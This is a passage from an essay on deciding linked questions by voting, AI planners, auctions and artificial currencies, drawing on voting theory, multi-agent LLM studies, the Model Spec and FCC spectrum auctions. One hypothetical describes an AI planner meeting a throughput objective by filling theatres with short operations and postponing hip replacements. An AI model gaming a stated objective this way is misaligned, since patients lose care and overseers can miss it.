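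In an earlier version of the paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker describe that case in detail. In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. None of the about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots in the researchers' data matched the combination that won there. This is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations. Three environmental bond proposals on the same ballot are a stronger example. The winning combination approved two and rejected one, but fewer than 6% of voters had chosen it, while 26% had approved all three and 25% had rejected all three.

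A package without direct supporters may still be an acceptable compromise. In the three-voter example, each voter got the result they wanted on two of the three proposals. The danger is greater when preferences are not separable, as in the hospital example. Lacy and Niou document a paradox of this kind in a real online vote.

Separable preferences don't remove the problem completely. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) discusses a paradox that arises even when the questions are independent. Suppose five people vote on three unrelated proposals and care equally about each. Two of them want all three proposals. The other three each want only one, and each wants a different one. Every proposal passes by three to two. But three of the five voters dislike two of the three results, so a majority would have preferred all three proposals to fail.

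When questions are linked, voters also have to guess how the other votes will go. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, point out that a single vote matters only when the result is very close, so a careful voter should ask how the other questions would probably turn out if this one were close. Few people will do this for 28 propositions.

Holding the votes one after another removes some of the guesswork and rules out a package that loses to every other. This protection is weak because it excludes only the very worst package, so the second worst can still win. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* proves that when voters look ahead, the winner can be close to the bottom of everyone's ranking, with nearly every other package better for all of them. Changing the order of the questions does not always help.

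Trading votes gives the same protection as sequential voting, and Lacy and Niou observe that both are easier in a legislature than in a referendum. Legislators who trade votes make contracts in Fuller's sense, so bargaining is part of the remedy for voting's problems. AI agents might let millions of ordinary voters trade votes too, but voters with weaker agents would probably get worse trades, as people with weaker agents did in Project Deal.

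Brams and colleagues suggest letting people vote on whole packages, for example by approving as many as they like. This suits the hospital's four packages, but no ballot could list 268 million. A compact preference language could help by letting voters state conditions such as "yes to the clinic, but only if the ward stays closed". *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) notes that researchers have combined such languages with sequential elections. If people vote on the questions in order, and each answer depends on the result of at most one earlier question, a voter can cover all 28 questions with 55 answers, one for the first question and two for each of the rest. But a shared budget can link every question to all the others, and the list of conditions may then be as long as the list of packages.

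Software could instead search the packages and present a short list. The Habermas Machine similarly predicts how members would rank many statements before asking them to rank a few. People would then vote on complete packages, as they should when questions are linked, but the software would have great power over the result because it chose the list.

### When separate votes are safe from manipulation

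Separate votes on linked questions can also reward people for misreporting what they want. If group 1 in the hospital example votes against the ward, its favourite project, only the clinic opens. Group 1 then gets 6 points instead of the 0 it gets when both open.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which issue-by-issue voting gives nobody a reason to do this. In the paper's model, an AI system makes many choices between two actions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each person values an action by adding up its features, with fixed weights, and their total welfare is an average over all the system's choices.

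In this setting, each choice can have its own vote. If the votes record only which side people take, and an extra vote for one side never hurts it, they are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Exaggerating doesn't help, because the votes ignore how strongly people feel. A false vote can only push that one result away from what the voter wants, and it doesn't improve any other result for them. When everyone has the same preferences, the system does what they all want.

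The guarantee assumes that the result of one choice never changes the value of another, which is false for the hospital. A richer list of features can represent links within a single choice, so the method could handle a vote between two complete packages. But it cannot represent a clinic whose value depends on a separate vote about the ward. With three or more packages, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem poses a more general obstacle to honest voting.

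In the same model, if there are only two replies to compare and other idealised assumptions hold, a system trained on human feedback has the same average effect as one that picks a random rater for each question and follows that rater's choice. This fits the Borda result, because with two replies, a reply's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it.

Ignoring the strength of preferences protects the vote from exaggeration, but it can lower total welfare when a small group has a great deal at stake and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much total welfare a random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one person drawn by lot, can lose in such cases. They found smaller losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and AI replies.

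For the AI replies, Wojtowicz and colleagues used the preferences of 2,387 people. A system that maximised total welfare would have left some of these people worse off than random choices would, as would a system trained on pooled feedback and the strategyproof one. Adding a minimum level of welfare for each person prevented harm below that level but lowered the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the minimum, a difficulty that minimum terms also raise in bargaining.

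### Votes among copies of an AI system

AI researchers also use voting to reduce error rather than to aggregate preferences. They ask several copies of a model the same question and take the most common answer, because copies that make different random mistakes will often agree on the right one. The copies have no interests for the vote to express, so adding more of them doesn't make the result more representative. A vote among people can both express interests and reduce error. Residents might vote for the clinic because they want it or because they believe it will save more lives, and the ballot doesn't show which reason they had.

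In multi-agent debate, the copies first discuss the question. Each one answers, reads the others' answers, and may change its own over several rounds. The copies cooperate, unlike in the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, where two opponents try to persuade a judge.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested how much the discussion adds. They ran groups of five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. The table shows average accuracy.

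| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best version of discussion followed by a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On average, voting alone did better than every version of the discussion. The gap for Qwen was largest in arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the best discussion 84%. Discussion did slightly better on some tasks. On medical questions, for example, Qwen's best discussion scored 81.6% and its vote 79.4%, though Llama's vote did better than its discussion. Giving the Qwen copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, raised both scores (to 84.2% and 82.4%) but did not widen the gap.

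Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. A copy's belief is like an urn of ten balls, six of them marked with the correct answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random, and when it hears another copy's answer, it adds a ball with that answer to its urn. If the other copy also has a 60% chance of being right, the expected share of correct balls is (6 + 0.6)/11, which is still 60%. Discussion may help or hurt on a particular question, but on average it doesn't change the copy's chance of being right (the belief is a martingale). Voting does improve accuracy. If five independent copies choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

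The theorem assumes that each copy counts the answers it receives and does not judge the arguments for them. When the researchers made copies keep any correct answer they gave, Qwen's average accuracy rose to as much as 83.6%. Discussion could therefore add a lot if some part of the process recognised correct answers. Adversarial debate gives that job to the judge and rewards the opponent for exposing errors. *Debate or Vote* gives good reason to doubt the value of cooperative discussion among copies of small models, but it didn't test debate before a judge.

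*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) kept the discussion and changed only how the group reached its decision. Three copies of a Llama 3 model discussed each question, then either voted or continued until enough of them agreed. Voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher on reasoning tasks, though almost all of that gain came from two of the three tasks. Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on tests of knowledge, perhaps because the copies checked one another's facts. Accuracy rose slightly with more copies and fell slightly with more rounds of discussion before the vote. When the copies could approve any number of answers, they often approved all of them, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision.

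All but one of the benchmarks in *Debate or Vote* have correct answers that do not depend on anyone's preferences. On the exception, models have to identify which of two replies human raters preferred. Neither voting nor ordinary discussion scored above 54% on it with either model, and guessing would score about 50%.

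## Managerial direction by an AI planner

Copies of a model that vote on several questions separately can choose answers that don't fit together, because no copy is responsible for the whole set. A planner who decides all the questions together avoids this. For example, a football coach who moves Jones to quarterback can move the other ten players in the same decision. The coach only needs a view about which line-up is most likely to win, not a principle that governs Jones and the left end.

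Software can compare far more line-ups than a coach can. Eleven players can fill eleven positions in 39,916,800 ways, and a program that scored a million line-ups a second would check them all in 40 seconds. It would take about one second to check every combination of answers to the 20 linked yes-or-no questions, which would take a judge years, and it would not miss a package just because several answers had to change at once. But with 22 players to choose from, the search would take almost 11 months, so the planner would need shortcuts and might miss the best line-up.

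### Fuller on managers and subordinates

Fuller compared managerial direction with law in *The Morality of Law* (1964), especially in a reply to critics that he added in 1969. Subordinates follow directives to serve their superior's purposes, while citizens follow laws in pursuit of their own. Directives therefore mainly govern how subordinates deal with their superior, and laws mainly govern how citizens deal with one another.

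Fuller listed eight principles that lawmakers must respect if their rules are to work as law. He thought five of them apply to managers too, because a manager who ignores them won't get the job done. A manager's directives have to be available to subordinates, clear, consistent with one another, possible to carry out, and stable enough to act on.

The other three principles are that rules should be general, that they should not apply to the past, and that officials should follow the rules they have announced. Managers have no such duties to their subordinates. They can give one worker a special order or depart from their own standing instructions, and they have no reason to order someone to do something in the past.

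This freedom suits production, where circumstances keep changing. Fuller pointed out that managers have to consider every relevant circumstance, look for those nobody has mentioned, and reverse their decisions when conditions change. Judges work from the facts that declared principles make relevant, and they declare rights, which are of little use unless they stay reasonably stable. The judge in an AI debate is even more restricted because it depends on what the two debaters bring up.

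The same freedom worried Fuller, who considered in *Irrigation and Tyranny* (1965) how managerial direction can slide towards despotism. The essay responds to the historian Karl Wittfogel, who had argued that large irrigation works required central control of water and labour, and that the rulers who managed them came to hold total power. Irrigation choices are highly interdependent because a farmer who takes more water upstream changes what everyone downstream can grow.

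The historical evidence for Wittfogel's theory is disputed. In *Canal irrigation and local social organization*, Hunt and Hunt (1976) separated his claim about how states arose from his model of how a managerial, despotic state works. They noted that scholars had debated the first a great deal but, outside China, had debated the second relatively little. Fuller's list of principles suggests how management could slide into despotism even without canals. If a manager starts to direct people who have purposes of their own, those people lose the protection of general rules that bind the manager too.

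### Turning an objective into a plan

An AI planner could act as the manager of, for example, a hospital's operating theatres. The hospital's director first states an objective, such as treating as many patients as possible this month, and limits, such as a maximum of 50 hours a week for each surgeon. The planner searches for the complete schedule that best meets the objective within those limits. It then gives tasks to subordinate AI agents, one of which books staff while another orders supplies. If a surgeon falls ill, an agent reports it and the planner revises the whole schedule. The director reviews each schedule before it takes effect.

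The director can easily check that no surgeon works too long. Checking that no better schedule exists is much harder, and a judge in a debate over packages faces the same difficulty. Editing the schedule by hand is risky because moving one operation may leave another without an anaesthetist. Changing the objective or the limits and asking for a new plan is usually safer.

The director will probably need to do this, because the objective as stated rewards short operations. The planner could meet it by filling the theatres with cataract patients and postponing every hip replacement. Each operation on the schedule would be useful, so the director might notice the problem only by asking which patients had been left off.

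### One agent or a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single AI agent with central teams, which have a manager, and teams of equals, which don't. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the central teams, the manager divided up the task, checked the subordinates' work and combined it. In the teams of equals, the agents discussed the task over several rounds until they reached a consensus. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. The table shows average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks.

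| Task | One agent | Central team | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Having a manager made little difference overall. Across all six sets, teams with a manager succeeded 46.3% of the time, teams of equals 47.7% and single agents 46.6%. Whether the work could be split mattered much more. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a building game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The team with a manager assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could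 already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps everything it has learned in one record, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some of it. This supports having one planner consider all the interdependent choices together, but it counts against having that planner give parts of the problem to others to think about. The planner could still delegate carrying out a finished plan.

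The Minecraft tasks are only a rough stand-in for a polycentric choice, because their steps follow a fixed order, whereas the links between paintings run in every direction. A team with a larger budget than a single agent might also do better. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may need teams less. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse, and this finding held up best in the researchers' statistical checks.

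Managers did help catch some mistakes. Agents working alone overlooked something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for central teams and 11.2% for teams of equals. Central teams misread messages or clashed over assignments 1.8% of the time. Hybrid teams, in which agents answered to an orchestrator and also dealt directly with one another, did so 12.4% of the time. Fuller's advice that directives should be clear and consistent seems to apply to AI subordinates too.

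### Knowledge the planner doesn't have

A planner also needs to know the relevant facts. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 1999) compared a market of software agents with a central controller for allocating cooling in a simulated office building. The market did as well as the controller, even though the controller had access to information about the whole building.

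The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody planning an economy could have access to all the relevant facts, because they are scattered among millions of people who each know a little about particular circumstances. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) gives as examples small opportunities to save on production or transport and the tastes of local consumers. Hayek thought market prices could coordinate these millions of people without anyone collecting what they knew.

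Some of this knowledge is also hard to put into words. A theatre nurse may know which two surgeons work badly together but have never written it down, and might not think to mention it in an interview. The agent in Project Deal that bought a duplicate snowboard lacked the much simpler fact that its user already owned one.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It can record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it can process much more information than a head office could. Their economic model concerns who should hold the right to decide. If only the nurse can use what the nurse knows, that is a good reason to let the nurse decide. But if an AI system can learn the same things from years of theatre records, the hospital's management can use that knowledge too, and may then be better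 placed to decide.

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. But firms might centralise because it gives their owners more control, so the pattern doesn't prove that central decisions are better. In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb agrees that the framework rightly draws attention to the possibility that AI will centralise power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation, and warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. Fuller has a similar worry about irrigation, where the resource is water rather than information.

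Centralisation may also reduce the supply of knowledge. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar argue that people usually pick up general knowledge while learning about their own situation, and so add to what everyone knows. According to *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), the Stone Center's summary of their work, AI agents give people less reason to make that effort, and useful general knowledge could gradually disappear. A planner that learned from the theatre nurses might do well for years but then have less to learn from newer nurses.

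The reply to Hayek is therefore strongest where records are plentiful and circumstances are fairly stable, and weaker for linked choices that people have never faced before. For example, the Gallery's curators may not know how much they would want the Cézanne without the Renoir until somebody asks them, so the planner may not be able to find the answer in existing records.

### Choosing the weights

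A planner with all the facts would still need to know how much each interest counts. The hospital's two managers chose different projects from the same figures because one of them gave group 2 twice the weight. A faster search would have produced their choices sooner, but the choices would still have differed.

One way to avoid choosing weights directly is to have the planner aim for whatever people will vote for. Koster and colleagues tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four players received unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divided it among them. Choosing the rule was a linked problem because the rule affected how much people contributed, and so how much there was to divide.

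Suppose there are only two players. The richer one puts in 5 of their 10 coins and the poorer one puts in both of their 2, so the fund grows from 7 to 11.2. An equal division gives each player 5.6. Dividing the fund in proportion to the coins each player contributed gives the richer player 8 and the poorer one 3.2. Dividing it in proportion to the share of their own coins that each gave up gives the richer player about 3.7 and the poorer one about 7.5.

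The researchers trained an AI system on simulated players who imitated real people, and rewarded it for designing a rule that won votes. Real people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a further round. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three standard rules above. It took account of how little some players had started with, and returned almost nothing to players who contributed only a small share of what they had.

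The researchers did not have to decide how much equality should count against reward for contributing, but they did choose the majority vote as the objective to maximise, and they acknowledged the danger that a majority could neglect a minority. They presented the method as a way to design rules, not as a proposal for government by AI. Players could try each rule and feel its effects within minutes before voting, which people cannot do with a long-term strategy.

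### Who sets a model's purposes today

AI developers already have to decide whose purposes a model serves. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

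*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes layers of authority over OpenAI's models. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within whatever limits remain. This is managerial direction in Fuller's sense, with several superiors in a fixed order. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

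The arrangement handles weights quite well for a personal decision. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the Spec's example of a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows those assumptions and lets the user correct them. Pay, hours and commuting may be linked, but they are all part of one person's life, and that person can set the weights.

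The hospital's choice is harder because the director who gives the instructions is not one of the three groups. The Spec asks models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people they affect, but the five values that organise its guidance (faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) often conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Side effects may be most of what is at stake in a linked choice. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the principle of controlling them, though he reports the view that this changes little in practice.

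For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how models should behave. They largely agreed with its Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. The survey let people influence the Spec's boundaries, but OpenAI decided which changes to make. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the updated document. A planner might therefore not use the weights chosen for it, even if they were chosen well.

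### The dispute over ceding decisions

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. For example, they say people should drive much less if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

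Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who helped propose AI debate in 2018. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said that people will want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

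Executives at other companies objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a cure for cancer in return for losing all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Their objection applies even if AI decides well, because people may want a say in their future even when somebody else could choose better for them.

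Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that supporters of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions. He argued that nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency, even if those supporters were right, and that the same applies to government by AI. He wanted AI to help citizens find common ground and compromise while people made the political decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he also accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

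Amodei and Altman therefore have similar public positions on government by AI. Amodei's distinction is also useful for planners. The argument from self-driving cars works because almost everyone wants fewer crashes, so people can compare a car with a human driver on a measure they already accept. A planner that schedules operations using weights the hospital's board has chosen is completing a task in much the same way, but one that decides how much more weight to give the long-term ill than surgical patients is partly governing, even if the director asked only for a schedule.

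The critics' fear of a gradual handover is still reasonable, especially when decisions depend on each other. Suppose a city lets one planner set its clinic hours, bus routes and housing repairs together. Residents who want a different bus route can no longer change just the route, because the clinic hours depend on it. They have to ask the planner for a new plan, and the more the planner coordinates, the harder it is for anyone else to judge the downsides of a change.

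## Markets that allocate and markets that forecast

In a market, people who want something different can buy it without asking a planner to redo the whole plan, and prices adjust in response. Markets can also produce forecasts, because the price of a bet on an event is an estimate of how likely the event is. Somebody still has to decide what to do with that estimate, whereas trading in an allocation market settles who gets what.

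### How prices connect choices

When aluminium becomes more expensive, a carmaker may make some parts from steel and a drinks company may switch to plastic bottles. Their orders raise the prices of steel and plastic, and buyers of those materials adjust in turn. No buyer has to know why aluminium costs more or who else uses it, and nobody has to list all the affected parties, which Fuller's court could not do.

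Prices work best when one thing can replace another. In an auction, if the Gallery had won the Renoir, it would bid less for the Cézanne. But it would also want the Bellows more, and when one painting makes another more valuable, there may be no prices that lead to the best allocation. Suppose the Gallery would pay $10 million for the Renoir and the Bellows together but nothing for either alone. The Metropolitan would pay $6 million for either one and nothing extra for the second. The best outcome is for the Gallery to have both. To stop the Metropolitan from buying one, however, each painting has to cost at least $6 million, and the Gallery won't pay $12 million for a pair it values at $10 million. The museums could bid on packages instead, but ten paintings can be combined into more than a thousand packages.

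Prices also leave out effects on people who neither buy nor sell. Smoke from an aluminium smelter harms the neighbours, but the price of aluminium will not reflect that harm unless a law makes the smelter pay for it. The hospital's projects have the opposite problem, because once somebody has paid for the ward, people who paid nothing can use it too. Each group therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

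### How the United States gave out broadcast licences

Fuller thought court-like hearings were the wrong way for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, to choose between rival applicants. Botein (1972), in *Comparative Broadcast Licensing Procedures and the Rule of Law*, pointed out that Fuller never tested this criticism against what the commission did. The United States later tried two other methods of awarding licences, which provides some of the missing evidence.

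Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, dates the hearings for radio licences to the Radio Act of 1927. Regulators ranked the applicants by the "public interest", and the winner paid nothing for the licence but promised to serve the public. According to Penn State's *FCC Spectrum Auction Data*, the economist Paul Milgrom described the process as "lawyers and lobbyists arguing that their plans and clients were most deserving".

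The public interest is a vague standard, so the FCC developed more specific ones. For example, it preferred owners who would help run the station day to day, on the theory that they would provide better service. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that this preference was arbitrary and unlawful. The FCC's *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998) recounts that the commission then froze all its comparative cases. This fits Fuller's argument that a judge needs a principle and that some choices don't supply one. But Hazlett also blames politics, arguing that the hearings lasted so long partly because they gave regulators influence over broadcast content that the constitution limited their power to control directly. This problem is unrelated to how closely the licences were linked.

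Leo Herzel, then a student, proposed auctioning the licences in 1951, and the economist Ronald Coase argued for it again in 1959. Herzel took the idea from a debate about whether a socialist economy could allocate resources rationally, a question close to Fuller's example of courts that set every price. Congress resisted for decades. In 1981 it allowed lotteries instead, because the FCC had more than 1,400 mobile telephone licences to award. The commission held hearings for the first 30 markets and lotteries for the rest between 1984 and 1989. It received nearly 400,000 applications, many with paperwork from firms that specialised in preparing entries. Hazlett puts the waste at between $500 million and $1 billion. The lotteries kept politics out of the choice, but they didn't select the best user, and many winners sold their licences.

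Congress authorised licence auctions in 1993. The first ran from July 25 to 29, 1994. Bidders competed for ten nationwide licences over 47 rounds, which let them change their plans as prices rose. The winners paid $617 million. Congress left out radio and television until August 1997, when it told the FCC to auction commercial broadcast licences. Noncommercial stations stayed exempt. The FCC's *Closed Broadcast Auction No. 25 Closes* (1999) reports the sale of 118 broadcast permits in an auction that ended on October 8, 1999. The auction raised $57.8 million after discounts for some bidders, by the FCC's final count.

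The FCC told Congress that licences had taken an average of 720 days from application to award through hearings, 412 through lotteries and 233 through auctions, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The commission used the methods in different periods and for different kinds of licence, so those differences may explain some of the gap.

Auctions can also handle some of the links between licences. Kwerel and Strack, who worked at the FCC, explain in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001) that a company may need licences for many neighbouring areas. If the licences were awarded through hearings, the company would have to buy them one at a time from the winners, any of whom could hold out for a high price. An auction lets it assemble them at the start, although a bidder who wants a whole region may still win only part of it.

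However, the FCC's hearings were supposed to find the applicant who would serve the public best, whereas an auction finds the one who will pay most. Kwerel and Strack reply that the government can attach the same conditions to a licence whichever method it uses to choose the holder. On this view, officials decide what the public needs before the auction, which then determines only who provides it.

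### An auction with a planner inside it

By the 2010s, mobile phone companies wanted frequencies that television stations were using. The FCC therefore ran the incentive auction, in which it bought licences from some stations, moved others into a smaller set of channels and sold the cleared frequencies. The auction took 13 months in 2016 and 2017, according to *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017).

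This was a highly polycentric problem. Nearby stations on the same channel interfere with each other, so the channel that suits one station depends on which channels all its neighbours use. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes how the buying half worked. The FCC first offered each station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered the offers round by round. A station could drop out if it found its offer too low and stay on the air, possibly on a different channel. Before lowering a station's offer, the FCC used software to check whether that station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside every station that had already dropped out. If it could not, the FCC stopped lowering the offer and bought the station out at that price.

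An owner only had to decide whether each offer was good enough. The fitting was difficult because it is an NP-hard problem, which can take a computer impractically long to solve in the worst case. According to Communications of the ACM, software that could solve it at this scale came from more than a decade of research on designing algorithms from data.

Bidding in the FCC's broadcast incentive auction ended on March 30, 2017. The agency's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017) records winning bids of $19.77 billion from 50 bidders for 2,776 licences. Broadcasters received $10.05 billion, and at least $7.3 billion went towards reducing the federal deficit. TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* (2017) reports that 175 television stations took part in the sale.

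The auction is strong evidence that a market can settle a choice with thousands of interdependent parts, but it did not rely on prices alone. Prices revealed which stations would sell cheaply, which only the owners knew. A central program handled the interference between stations, much as a manager would. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, note that the designers had to settle the broadcasters' property rights as well as the rules of trade. They gave each station a right to stay on the air but no right to a particular channel. If every station had owned its channel, a few of them could have blocked the whole reorganisation.

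### Bidding over what a model writes

Researchers in mechanism design have adapted auctions to AI systems whose output several parties want to influence. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Duetting and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction for each token, meaning each word or piece of a word. Suppose an airline and a resort share one advertisement. Each has its own language model, which gives the probability of every possible next token, and each makes a bid. One way to combine them is to average the two models' probabilities, weighted by the bids:

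(b₁p₁ + b₂p₂) / (b₁ + b₂)

Here *b* is a party's bid and *p* is the probability its model gives to a token. Suppose the airline's model gives "flight" a probability of 80% and the resort's gives it 10%. If the airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1, the auction picks "flight" 62.5% of the time. If the airline raises its bid to 9, the auction picks it 73% of the time. Duetting and colleagues prove that the two incentive properties they want are equivalent to a condition of this general kind on how the combined output changes as a bid rises.

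The words of an advertisement depend on one another, and in this auction the parties settle them in order. Each model can respond to the text so far, but neither party can bid on the finished advertisement. This resembles voting on linked questions one after another. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) also objects that bidding on every token takes a lot of communication, and proposes bids on the finished output. In *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (2024), an auction decides how prominent each advertiser will be, and a language model then writes a summary that is supposed to respect those decisions.

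*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to move a model's reply closer to what they prefer. The payments are meant to give advertisers an incentive to report their preferences truthfully. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends the approach to images, so that several advertisers can share a banner that would otherwise go to only one of them.

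A developer could also charge for influence over training. Suppose three organisations share a model, and each supplies a reward model that scores replies by its own standards. If the developer trains the shared model to maximise the total score, any of them can gain by multiplying its own scores by ten. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule would remove that incentive by charging each organisation for the loss its scores cause the other two. To calculate each payment, the developer has to know how the other two would have fared with a model trained without that organisation's scores. This could require up to three extra training runs, or estimates of their results. The rule also guarantees honesty only if training finds the model with the highest total score, which it may not do.

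*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs* suggests that its auction could combine preferences over a model's behaviour more generally, wherever charging money is reasonable. Charging advertisers is clearly reasonable, because they want sales and already pay for attention. Charging is much less reasonable for a question such as how a model should talk to people about ending medical treatment, because bids would partly reflect how rich the bidders are.

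### A currency that money can't buy

When group 2 in the hospital example became richer, the payment rule switched to its favourite project. Kwerel and Strack argue that a business need not start out rich to win an auction, because investors will back whoever has the most profitable plan. They report that small businesses won licences in 22 of 27 non-broadcast auctions. However, Hazlett notes that some small firms that won with help from favourable government credit later declared bankruptcy. Kwerel and Strack's argument also doesn't extend to patients, since no investor will lend them money just because they badly want a clinic.

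Another answer is to have people bid with a currency that has no other use. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to food banks across the United States, has done this since 2005. Before then, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), it worked down a list of food banks ordered by need, offering each shipment to the one at the top. A food bank might wait a long time and then get a truckload of something it already had from local donors.

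Under the Choice System, food banks bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares. The auction runs twice a day, and Feeding America redistributes the spent shares daily. Food banks in poorer areas get more shares, and small ones can borrow, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025). Neighbouring food banks can bid jointly to save on transport. In one recent auction, a Missouri food bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

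The plan met resistance at first. The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?* quotes a director who told Canice Prendergast, an economist who advised the charity and helped design the system, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." But within half a year, 97% of food banks had won at least one load. In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017), Prendergast reports that the system allocates about 300 million pounds of food a year to more than 200 food banks. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, he found that their choices differed enormously from what the old system had sent them. Much of the gain came from some food banks choosing quality and others choosing quantity. The food supply also rose by about 100 million pounds around the time of the change, though the timing doesn't prove that the auctions caused it.

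The charity decides how much extra budget a poor area receives, which is the same kind of judgment as a manager's decision to count group 2 double. The market also shows which food bank needs cereal this week, which the manager didn't know.

Artificial currency works because bidders can save it for later loads. A food bank that overbids for snacks has fewer shares left for chicken, so its bids show how much it wants each load compared with the others. If the hospital gave each of its groups 100 shares for a single decision, none would have any reason to save them. Every group would bid all 100 on its favourite package, and the auction would end in a three-way tie. The method could therefore work for a developer that put hundreds of questions about a model's behaviour to the same groups, but not for a one-off strategy question.

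### Predicting what a person will conclude

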